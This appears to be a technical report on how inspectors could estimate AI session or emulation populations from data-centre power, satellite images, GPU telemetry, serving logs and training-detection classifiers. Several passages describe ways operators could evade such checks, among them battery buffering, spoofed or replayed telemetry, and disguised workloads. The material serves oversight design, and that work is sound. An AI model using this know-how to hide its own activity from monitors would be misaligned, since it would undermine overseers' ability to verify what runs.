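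Nameplate power is the power that manufacturers list for their equipment. It sets a ceiling on what the site could do with that equipment, but doesn't show that the equipment was switched on. European reporting uses two figures of this kind. Installed IT power is the total listed power of the equipment in the room, while rated IT load is the most that the building's wiring and cooling could support. A building with 20 MW of servers and room for 50 MW has an installed IT power of 20 MW and a rated IT load of 50 MW. An operator that cannot determine installed IT power may report rated IT load instead, if it says which figure it used.

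Researchers without meter readings often convert nameplate capacity into energy by assuming an average load. A Harvard-led study did this for 403 large American data centres, as described in Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* (the unit should be terawatt-hours). The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW. At full power all year they would use about 141 terawatt-hours, so the study's estimate of 82 implies an average load of about 58%. Nobody measured the load at those sites, and if it were 80%, they would have used 113 terawatt-hours.

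Annual totals are almost useless for detecting a short burst. Suppose a site draws a steady 20 MW and its operator raises this to 100 MW for one hour, perhaps to run several hundred copies of an emulation and then delete them. The burst adds 80 megawatt-hours:

| Reading period | Usual energy (MWh) | With the burst (MWh) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 175,200 | 175,280 | 0.05% |
| 30 days | 14,400 | 14,480 | 0.6% |
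| One day | 480 | 560 | 17% |
| One hour | 20 | 100 | 400% |

A run of warm days could easily change the energy used for cooling by more than 0.05% of the year's total. The daily figure would stand out at a site with such a steady load, but only hourly readings show how large the burst was. A one-minute burst would raise even the hourly total by less than 7%.

Frequent readings at the grid connection may still miss the burst if the site has a large battery. Ignoring losses, an 80 MWh battery could supply the whole extra load for the hour and then recharge at 1 MW over the next 80 hours, so the utility's meter would never show more than 21 MW. The inspector needs a meter between the battery and the servers to catch this.

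### Who can see a facility's power

The European Union has the most developed official reporting. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every May on the previous calendar year. IO+ puts the number of facilities at roughly 770. Centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026).

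The reports include total energy, IT energy, installed IT power, floor area, water use, waste heat and renewable energy. An official who has them can calculate the PUE and the average load on the IT equipment. For example, 10 MW of installed IT power running at full load would use 87,600 MWh in a year, so a reported IT energy of 52,560 MWh means an average load of 60%.

None of the indicators covers the number or type of accelerators. Operators report a performance rating for their servers, but they may look it up by the CPU's part number, which would reveal little about a machine whose accelerators do most of the computing. The regulation also required figures for data traffic in and out of the building, which might have provided a rough check on how much a facility was used. The September 2026 revision drops that requirement, National Law Review reports.

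The Commission and the government of the country concerned can see each facility's figures, but must keep them confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the Union, including the number of reporting centres, their combined energy use and their average PUE. Centres are grouped by size in these statistics, and the top category begins at 10 MW, so it includes both a 12 MW building and a campus a hundred times larger.

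The 2026 revision would make part of this record public. From August 2027, each facility would have a public label grading its PUE from A to G, subject to a two-month period in which the European Parliament and the Council could object. The label would not disclose the site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom, so an outsider would know what proportion of the energy reached the IT equipment but not the amount.

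The United States is at an earlier stage. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, started voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area, and asked each to report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The agency's head wrote that it planned to follow them with a mandatory survey, in a letter quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

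In November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual form for every data centre with an IT design capacity of 1 MW or more. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, starting in 2027, and would publish only aggregates. The notice leaves open whether answering would be compulsory. Until the survey runs, national totals depend on models. For instance, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses equipment shipments and estimates of each device's annual electricity use.

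Utilities have better data on individual sites because they bill large customers from frequently read meters. This data would miss on-site generation, and it doesn't show how a site divides its power internally. Regulators are beginning to collect some of these records. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on American legal coverage, the US federal energy regulator has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads.

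Data centre operators in Texas have been far more willing to share information with the state's grid operator than with the public. At the governor's direction, the grid operator sent data centres a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects responded. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and location. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that only six projects had indicated that they were willing by 3 December 2026. Developers may be reluctant partly because they don't want to reveal exact locations, and the grid operator has since offered to publish only the county.

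### Estimating power from satellite images

People outside government can get a rough figure from photographs. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and modern AI data centres produce so much that the cooling equipment usually stands beside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling in a satellite image, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit with a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas give the site's power:

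IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At one building in Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

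Estimates for other sites are less certain. Epoch AI's model could in principle be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit can run at different operating points. But its predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, such as chip counts. Epoch AI used some of those values to tune the model, so the agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. At that accuracy, a site estimated at 100 MW would probably have between 71 and 140 MW, a range too wide to show that an operator had exceeded a quota by a third.

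Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later found that the units were air-cooled condensers. Some buildings show almost no cooling equipment from above. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's accelerators. An operator that wanted to avoid attention might choose such a design, although Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

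Satellite images are more useful when combined with other records. Local authorities publish permits that list the power of each backup generator, and companies sometimes disclose a site's capacity. For the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six power figures, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. As of November 2026, it estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A society that enforced a limit using satellite images alone would therefore first have to find many of the buildings.

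Independent analysts would also have trouble repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model privately, while Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Even a perfect reading of the cooling equipment would give only the maximum load the site can cool, which is an upper limit on its activity.

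### From power to a number of chips

The last step converts megawatts into accelerators. Because chips differ, analysts often use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the hardware's peak performance. Epoch AI bases the unit on 1.979 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Shiller lists about twice that for the H100, 4 quadrillion, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic, and Epoch AI finds that most uses do not benefit from this feature.

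OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's year-end capacity at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI converts these to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.743 million H100-equivalents. The figures work out to about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023, 1.6 in 2024 and 1.1 in 2025.

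The ratio fell because newer chips do more work per watt, so a conversion needs to specify which year's ratio it uses. A reading of 10 MW would mean about 5,200 H100-equivalents at the 2023 ratio and 9,200 at the 2025 ratio. Epoch AI's figures for one site suggest that the ratio will keep falling. *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site now has 237 MW of IT power for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 395 MW for 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each.

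The estimate of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for OpenAI is uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the 2025 total runs from 1.251 to 2.185 million H100-equivalents, which puts the ratio between 0.9 and 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI also derived the total partly from the power figure, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, so the ratio cannot serve as an independent check on those assumptions. The ratio also depends on whether the power figure includes cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.2, excluding this overhead would lower the ratio by a sixth.

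The number of H100-equivalents can also differ from the number of physical chips. If every accelerator had a listed power of 1,000 watts and needed 2,090 watts at the facility level, 1.9 GW would support about 910,000 of them, roughly half the number of H100-equivalents. An inspector counting chips could therefore get the lower number without contradicting the estimate. The H100-equivalent is the better unit for estimating operations because it already measures performance.

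Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about equally between inference, which serves users, and research, which includes training. On that split, inference had the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100s.

All of these totals describe capacity. If a site with 100 MW of chips draws half the power it would at full load, the operator may have switched off half the chips, or all of them may be running below full power. The electricity meter gives the same reading in both cases, so distinguishing them requires power sensors on the chips.

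## What accelerator and server telemetry can report

An accelerator sends monitoring software a stream of data, called telemetry, that includes its power draw, temperature, memory in use and several measures of how busy the chip is. For an inspector who wants to count minds, the serving log will be the most useful source and the chip's best-known reading the least useful.

### GPU utilization

People who say that a GPU is busy are usually referring to the "GPU utilization" percentage in nvidia-smi, the monitoring tool that NVIDIA supplies with its drivers. A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, which are small jobs such as multiplying two arrays. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilization as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. That period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

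The percentage doesn't depend on how much of the chip the kernel uses. A GPU has many processors that work in parallel (an H100 has more than a hundred), and a kernel that runs on one of them for the whole period gives the same 100% as a kernel that runs on all of them. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) ran a test program on 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the processors in an RTX 3090, a gaming card, and the power draw rose at each step. Under NVIDIA's definition, utilization would have been 100% at all six settings.

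The same thing happens with a language model. Each pass through the weights is a series of kernels, and the next pass follows at once, so a single session that writes without pausing can keep the reading near 100%. If 99 more sessions join the batch, the chip runs much the same kernels on larger arrays, and the reading barely changes.

In practice, the utilization figure often jumps between its extremes. In a post titled *GPU utilization* on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that an RTX 5080 swung between about 0% and 100% with both small and large models. An hourly average is somewhat more useful. If it is 40%, the chip was idle for 60% of the hour and can have produced at most 40% of the tokens it would have produced running continuously. But even an average of 0% doesn't mean that the chip held no sessions, because sessions waiting for a user's next message can stay in memory without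 running any kernels.

Two related readings are easy to misinterpret. NVIDIA's "memory utilization" is the percentage of time the chip spent reading or writing its main memory, not how full the memory is. According to NVIDIA's manual, the tool can also list the programs computing on each chip, but one serving program usually handles every session on the chip, so the list could have a single entry for several hundred sessions.

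### Counters inside the chip

NVIDIA's software for monitoring large numbers of chips, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), gives access to more detailed counters. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* describes four that bear on the estimate:

- Processor activity is the fraction of clock cycles in which a processor has at least one group of threads at work.
- Occupancy is the number of thread groups on the processors, as a fraction of the most they could hold.
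- Tensor activity is the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply arrays, are working.
- Memory activity is the fraction of cycles in which the chip is moving data to or from its main memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.

At the lowest setting of Yang and colleagues' test, processor activity would have been roughly 1% while utilization would have been 100%. For language models, comparing tensor activity with memory activity is more informative. Because the sessions in a batch share each pass through the weights, tensor activity should rise with batch size, while memory activity changes much less.

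Engineers usually express the useful arithmetic as model FLOP utilization (MFU), the fraction of the chip's peak rate that goes into running the model:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each and running on a single H100, needs about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion FLOP in total. Generating 30 tokens a second for one session therefore takes 4.2 trillion FLOP/s, about 0.2% of the chip's 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion. The chip also has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes 2.1 terabytes a second, about 63% of the H100's listed memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second.

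| Load on the chip | GPU utilization | MFU | Bandwidth used to read weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session, writing constantly | Near 100% | 0.2% | 63% |
| 30 sessions, all writing constantly | Near 100% | 6.4% | 63% |
| 90 sessions, each writing a third of the time | Near 100% | 6.4% | 63% |

The 90 sessions in the last row take turns, so 30 are writing at any moment. MFU depends on the number of tokens the chip produces, so it differs between one session and 30, which makes it a good basis for estimating mind-seconds. It is the same for 30 sessions and 90 because both loads produce 900 tokens a second.

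An inspector can estimate the batch size from arithmetic throughput and memory traffic. In the example, 2.1 terabytes of traffic a second divided by 70 gigabytes of weights gives 30 passes a second. Dividing 900 tokens a second by 30 passes a second gives 30 tokens per pass, one for each session in the batch. Without token counts, the inspector could try the same calculation with tensor activity as a rough substitute for MFU.

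Comparing a chip's arithmetic with its memory traffic gives the closest estimate of the number of sessions that its counters can provide, but the estimate would be hard to use. The inspector has to know the model's size, which no counter reports, and the estimate omits sessions that are waiting to be processed. Reading a long prompt adds arithmetic without adding a session, and the sessions' KV caches add memory traffic. Some models also read only part of their weights for each token, so memory traffic can't be converted simply into a number of passes through the model.

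A chip can show low utilization and still have no room for more sessions. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, point out that MFU and the equivalent measure for memory bandwidth can both be low because the chip runs out of memory capacity before the batch is large enough to keep its other parts busy. Long agent sessions make this more likely, since a coding agent's context, the text it is working with, can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens.

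### Power readings on the chip

Accelerators also measure their own power draw, and for years researchers mostly took these readings at face value. Yang and colleagues reviewed seven studies that relied on them and found that five gave no details of how they took the measurements. They also tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs of over 25 models, from the first generation with power readings to the H100. On some cards they could fit an external meter between the power supply and the GPU.

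They found that the reading was usually within 5% of the true power when the load was steady. NVIDIA claimed an accuracy of 5 watts in its documentation, but on an H100 drawing 700 watts, 5% is 35 watts. Each card's error stayed nearly proportional to its power draw, probably because the resistor that the sensor uses to measure current differed slightly from its nominal value. Readings from one card can therefore be compared with each other more reliably than with readings from another card.

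Changing loads caused much larger errors. The sensor on an A100 or H100 updated every 100 milliseconds but averaged only the last 25, which left 75% of the running time unmeasured. Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program four times on an A100 and got readings between 80 and 200 watts. When they measured the energy of single runs of nine real workloads, the error averaged 39% and reached 70%. They reduced the average error to about 5% by repeating each program many times, adding short delays on chips with gaps in their sampling, and discarding the readings from the start of each run.

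The GH200 combines a GPU and a CPU in one package. Its "instant" power reading covered 20 milliseconds in every 100 and included the CPU's power as well as the GPU's. An inspector who took this reading for the GPU alone, then added a separate estimate for the host's power, would count the CPU's energy twice.

These errors matter less for a monthly energy total than for a short event. Over a month, the sensor samples both busy and quiet periods, so the average should come close to the true one unless the load repeats in step with the sampling. Errors from individual resistors may also cancel across thousands of chips, although Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. But if an operator ran hundreds of copies of an emulation for a fraction of a second, the sensor could miss much of the burst.

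Yang and colleagues' figures describe the drivers of 2023, when the meaning of the power readings was already changing. On some cards, the default reading was a one-second average under older drivers, a 100-millisecond average under driver version 530, and a one-second average again after that. Newer drivers offer the instant and average readings as separate options. An inspector therefore needs to record the driver version and the option along with the wattage.

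NVIDIA's library also has a counter that keeps a running total of each chip's energy use, so an inspector can subtract the reading at the start of the month from the reading at the end. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, used this counter for four weeks on 208 H100s in a working cluster. They found that a newer, counter-based measure of utilization tracked power more closely than the nvidia-smi percentage. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) presents the energy counters as a response to the problems Yang and colleagues identified.

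More recent checks against external meters are fairly encouraging. *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that NVIDIA's instant power reading on an RTX 4000 Ada agreed reasonably well with an external meter, but was too slow to show fine detail. The older averaged reading was inadequate for measuring the energy of a single kernel. On AMD's W7700, the built-in readings matched the meter closely. Both are workstation cards, so the results may not apply to the accelerators in AI data centres.

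Even an exact power reading can correspond to many different numbers of sessions. *Minos* (2026) reports that AMD's MI300X accelerator draws about 170 watts when nearly idle, so a thousand of them would draw about 170 kilowatts without writing any tokens. Power also depends on what the sessions are doing. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) separates inference into three phases: reading prompts, which takes intensive computation; writing tokens, which uses less power; and idling. A chip reading long documents for a few sessions may therefore draw more power than one writing tokens for many.

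### Memory in use

Each session has its own KV cache, but the amount of memory in use often doesn't show how many sessions are running, because many serving programs reserve most of the chip's memory when they start and then divide it among sessions themselves. This is faster than requesting more memory from the driver each time. Memory use might be a better guide to the number of sessions if software allocated memory only when a session needed it.

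An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. If the operator sets the serving software to claim 90% of it, the driver will report about 127 gigabytes in use as soon as the software starts. With a 70-gigabyte model, about 57 gigabytes of this would be space for KV caches. The reading stays at 127 whether that space is empty or full, because the driver counts all the memory the software has claimed.

A memory reading does put limits on what a chip could be holding. A chip with 127 gigabytes in use cannot be holding a 200-gigabyte model by itself, and its sessions' caches must fit in the memory left over by the weights. To count the sessions, the inspector has to query the software that manages that memory.

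### Serving logs

Serving programs such as vLLM track running and queued requests, the share of the KV cache in use, and the tokens read and written. These figures come closest to a census because the software must keep sessions separate to send each reply to the right user.

A request is one call to the model, while a session may consist of hundreds of calls with pauses in between. The number of running requests therefore understates the number of open sessions:

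open sessions = running requests ÷ fraction of the time a session has a request running

Coding agents usually wait only briefly for their tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware benchmark that replays real coding sessions, including the agent's waits for tools such as a test program. These waits last up to five seconds, with a median of about one. An agent that writes for ten seconds between one-second waits has a request running for ten seconds in every eleven, so 1,000 running requests would mean about 1,100 agents. People take longer to respond. If a user needs a minute to read and answer a reply that took ten seconds to write, the same 1,000 requests would mean about 7,000 open conversations. The number of running requests would be the right count for a law that covered only minds that are thinking, but a law about deletion would also have to count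 the conversations waiting for a user's reply.

Cache use is harder to turn into a count because sessions differ in length. Requests in the Artificial Analysis benchmark contain about 27,000 tokens of input on average, so a cache with space for 2.7 million tokens could hold 100 of them. A coding agent's session can reach 300,000 tokens, and the same cache could hold only nine of that size. The software may also keep data from finished requests in the cache in case a user returns, so a full cache can include sessions that have ended.

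The number of tokens written is the most direct record of activity, and their timestamps give each session's speed. If the law sets a figure for tokens per subjective second, an inspector can convert tokens written directly into mind-seconds. Tokens read need more care because the server doesn't have to reprocess input it retrieves from its KV cache. Artificial Analysis includes this cached input in total throughput, but a log that counted it would make the facility look busier than it was.

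The operator's software writes the log, so an inspector has to consider whether it is complete. Artificial Analysis checks the server's token counts by retokenizing the text with the model's own tokenizer. A regulator could do this with a sample of conversations, but someone would have to read what users wrote, and the check wouldn't find sessions missing from the log.

If an inspector knows how much energy a given model and chip use per token under various loads, they can spot a chip that used far more energy than its logged tokens explain and ask why. Artificial Analysis measures each accelerator's power during its tests, which gives such figures for known numbers of agents. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a public dataset that pairs power readings, taken about every 100 milliseconds, with a timeline of requests. It covers the A100, H100 and H200 running several sizes of the Qwen3 and Llama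 3.1 models. Neither source would let an inspector detect a small number of hidden sessions, because an extra session in a large batch adds little to the energy used.

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's chips, the developer keeps the serving log, while the cloud company can often read the chips' telemetry. To hide a large number of sessions, the developer would have to leave them out of the log and also explain the activity the cloud company had recorded. This check is missing when a company owns its data centres, because it holds both the log and the telemetry.

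In September 2026 Anthropic stated that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Outsiders could not have worked out that number from the company's electricity use or chip utilization, because either measurement would fit many different numbers of agents. Anthropic could count the agents because its own software starts and tracks them.

Anthropic also chose what to count. The figure covers one internal platform, so it leaves out customers' sessions and anything the company runs elsewhere. An agent may consist of several sessions, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 30,000 were writing and how many were waiting for a tool. A regulator that received such a number in a quarterly return would have to ask how the company defines an agent, when it took the count and how many sessions the count represents. The statement does show that a large operator can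 count its agents.

### Telling training from inference

Estimating the population also requires the share of accelerator energy that goes to running minds. Job records contain this information, and several 2026 studies show that an inspector could also check the split between training and inference from physical readings. These studies come from research on agreements to limit AI training, and none includes a count of minds.

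Training leaves traces in telemetry because it takes more computation than inference. Before each weight update, the software works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as running the text through the model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for such traces in nine readings that NVIDIA chips report as standard, including power, temperature, memory and utilization. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

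They then fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to decide whether each 30-second stretch was training. On runs it had not seen before, it was right 98.2% of the time, identifying 98.9% of training correctly and mislabelling 3.1% of everything else as training. If a facility spent 10% of its chip time on training, a classifier with these error rates would report about 13%. The inspector would then put the remaining share at about 87% instead of 90%, which is a minor error for a population estimate.

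That remaining share would still include more than language models. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of inference included image classification and speech-to-text, and their yes-or-no test groups these with rendering and mining. The classifier could therefore reduce the energy attributed to minds by excluding training, but it couldn't show that all the rest came from candidates for minds.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) classified workloads as training, inference or unrelated to AI. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models held out of its training data. It relied heavily on a short dip in power that occurs when the software updates the weights, because the chip is then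 mostly moving data.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to the work that an operator had declared, which was writing tokens, reading prompts and idling. The detector raises an alarm when the GPU's supply current no longer resembles that work. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training inserted into ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a facility with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would need a way to choose which alarms to follow up. The test also used a very small model, with 168 million weights.

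*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter for the whole facility could detect training, since sensors on every chip would be expensive. When many chips train one model together, they all compute and then all exchange results, repeating the cycle about once a second. Power rises while they compute and falls while they exchange results. Inference has no such common rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the batch.

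The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test for one fixed frequency fails. Kimpson and colleagues' method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. The method detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of the recordings without a large training run. It needs at least two readings a second, so hourly data, which would reveal a one-hour burst, are too coarse for it.

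All of these results come from simulated power data. Because the method detects only the rhythm of training, other equipment with a similar cycle could set it off, and equipment that smooths the power draw would weaken the signal. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about three false alarms a day if the inspector tested every five-minute period separately.

Training would be harder to detect if operators deliberately disguised it. In the tests on real chips, the detection rate stayed high against most disguises but fell below half for some that the classifier had not been trained to recognise. Under a quota on minds, an operator hiding minds would instead try to make inference look like training or some unrelated job, which these studies did not set out to test.

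Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because a classifier might label the model's attempts at tasks as inference and the weight updates between them as training. These labels could help if the law counted the attempts, but they would give the wrong total if the law exempted entire training runs.

These methods label the kind of work done during a stretch of time, but none of them measures how much inference is taking place. Gargiulo and Kulp, like Kimpson, chose features that don't depend on the absolute size of the current, because the shape of the signal identifies the work. The label would therefore be the same for one session or a hundred.

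### Monitoring a whole fleet

Large operators gather telemetry from all their chips into one system. NVIDIA's DCGM provides its detailed counters once a second by default and ten times a second at most, but an operator may not have them switched on. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, users of Run:ai, the company's platform for sharing GPUs among jobs, have to enable the detailed counters before the platform will display them. An inspector examining past activity might therefore find records of GPU utilization but none of tensor activity.

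AMD offers similar readings for its chips. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* includes the share of a chip's processors that each program occupies. This would help to distinguish a serving program from a training job on the same chip, but not to distinguish the sessions inside the serving program from one another.

Stored records are usually coarser than what the chip can provide. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes a system that collects readings from both makers' chips every ten seconds by default. A session writing 30 tokens a second would produce 300 tokens between two readings. A ten-second interval is adequate for daily averages, but a copy that existed for five seconds could start and end between two readings without affecting any stored value.

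The inspector must also be able to trust that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the on-chip sensors, so it could report invented values or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Their external sensor avoids this problem but requires physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site. Rahman and Tajdari would keep the built-in readings and protect them with hardware that prevents tampering, a signature on every reading, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. With those protections, the readings would reliably show what each chip was doing, but the inspector would still need the serving log to count sessions.

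| Reading | What it constrains | Who holds it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | The share of time in which the chip had any work | Whoever operates the chips | The amount of work, the model, the number of sessions or their run speed |
| Processor, tensor and memory counters | Arithmetic and memory traffic; with the model's size, roughly how many sessions are in the batch | Whoever operates the chips, if the counters are on | The model's identity, waiting sessions, or links between sessions |
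| MFU | Total tokens per second | The company running the model, which has the token counts | How many sessions share the tokens, or the run speed of each |
| On-chip power | The energy each chip used | Whoever operates the chips | What the energy was for |
| Memory in use | The most working state the chip could be holding | Whoever operates the chips | Whether the reserved space contains any sessions |
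| Classification from power traces | The share of time spent on training | An inspector with a sensor, or the operator | The model's identity, the number of sessions or their run speed |
| Serving log | Requests, tokens and the writing speed of each session | The company running the model | Whether the log is complete, or which sessions form one agent unless the software labels them |

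## From accelerator energy to operations, tokens and mind-seconds

An inspector can find the energy spent running minds by metering the accelerators and subtracting the energy used for training. To convert that energy into subjective time, the inspector can estimate how many operations the chips performed or, for language models, use a benchmark of the energy a similar system needed per token. On one recent system, the two methods could easily differ by a factor of 27, and the benchmark is the better guide.

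### Operations per joule

The calculation by operations is

mind-seconds = accelerator joules × peak FLOP per joule × achieved utilization ÷ FLOP per mind-second

Achieved utilization here means MFU, not the percentage in nvidia-smi, which would usually be far too high.

NVIDIA's H100, introduced in 2022, has a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a listed power of 700 watts, or about 2.8 trillion operations per joule. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the B200, introduced in 2024, a peak of 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. At its listed power of 1,000 watts, that is 9 trillion operations per joule. The B200 figure applies only to models that run at 4 bits. An inspector who used it for a hall of H100s would overstate the possible operations more than threefold.

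### Operations per token

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids that link a layer's inputs to its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the layer needs two million FLOP per token. Adding this up over all layers gives the usual rule of about two FLOP per weight per token, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also uses.

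The rule of two FLOP per weight leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares a new token with the stored keys of earlier tokens and combines their values. Each earlier token in the session adds arithmetic to this step, so the rule gives a minimum, and it underestimates by more as an agent's session gets longer.

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token to a few of them. The weights that a token passes through are the model's active parameters. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, put the August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At two FLOP per active parameter, each token needs about 98 billion FLOP. An inspector who counted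 all 1.6 trillion parameters would get 3.2 trillion FLOP per token, about 33 times too many, and would underestimate the number of tokens by the same factor.

Companies that keep their weights private often don't publish the number of active parameters, so an inspector would need the developer to disclose it. The inspector would also need the law's figure for tokens per subjective second. DeepSeek V4 Pro would use about 0.8 trillion FLOP per mind-second at 8.3 tokens, a figure based on the speed of human thought, and 27 trillion at 278 tokens, the highest figure from the comparison of GPT-5 with human workers.

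### Operations in a brain

An emulation's FLOP per mind-second can be defined without a token convention, as the rate at which its software must compute to keep pace with a living brain, but nobody knows what that rate is.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares several methods of estimation, one of which counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a neuron fires on average perhaps once every one to ten seconds. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals through synapses per second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, modeling them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

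Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A program could do this without copying anyone's brain, so his estimate may be too low for an emulation that has to preserve one person's memories and character.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom address emulation directly in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that sets out levels of detail at which software might reproduce a brain. The two coarsest levels represent the brain as functional modules and as connected regions, and would probably lose most of what distinguishes one person from another. Each later level assumes that the software can safely ignore anything finer than the detail it tracks. The last column below gives the power needed at run speed 1 if H100s worked constantly at their 8-bit peak:

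| Level | Detail assumed to be enough | FLOP/s | Power on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons, and the links between groups | 10^15 | 350 W |
| Spiking network | The firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse | 10^18 | 350 kW |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in many small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 3.5 GW |
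| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 3.5 TW |
| Proteome | The above, plus protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^26 | 35 TW |
| Protein complexes | The above, plus the states of groups of joined proteins | 10^27 | 350 TW |
| Distribution of complexes | The above, plus where those groups sit inside each cell | 10^30 | 350,000 TW |
| Single molecules | The position and random movement of every molecule | 10^43 | Thousands of times the Sun's output |

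A final level would add quantum interactions within and between molecules.

Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million. A megawatt of H100s could produce at most about 2,800 mind-seconds per second at Carlsmith's central estimate, and fewer than three at the spiking-network level. At the electrophysiology level, the same hardware would take about an hour to produce one mind-second.

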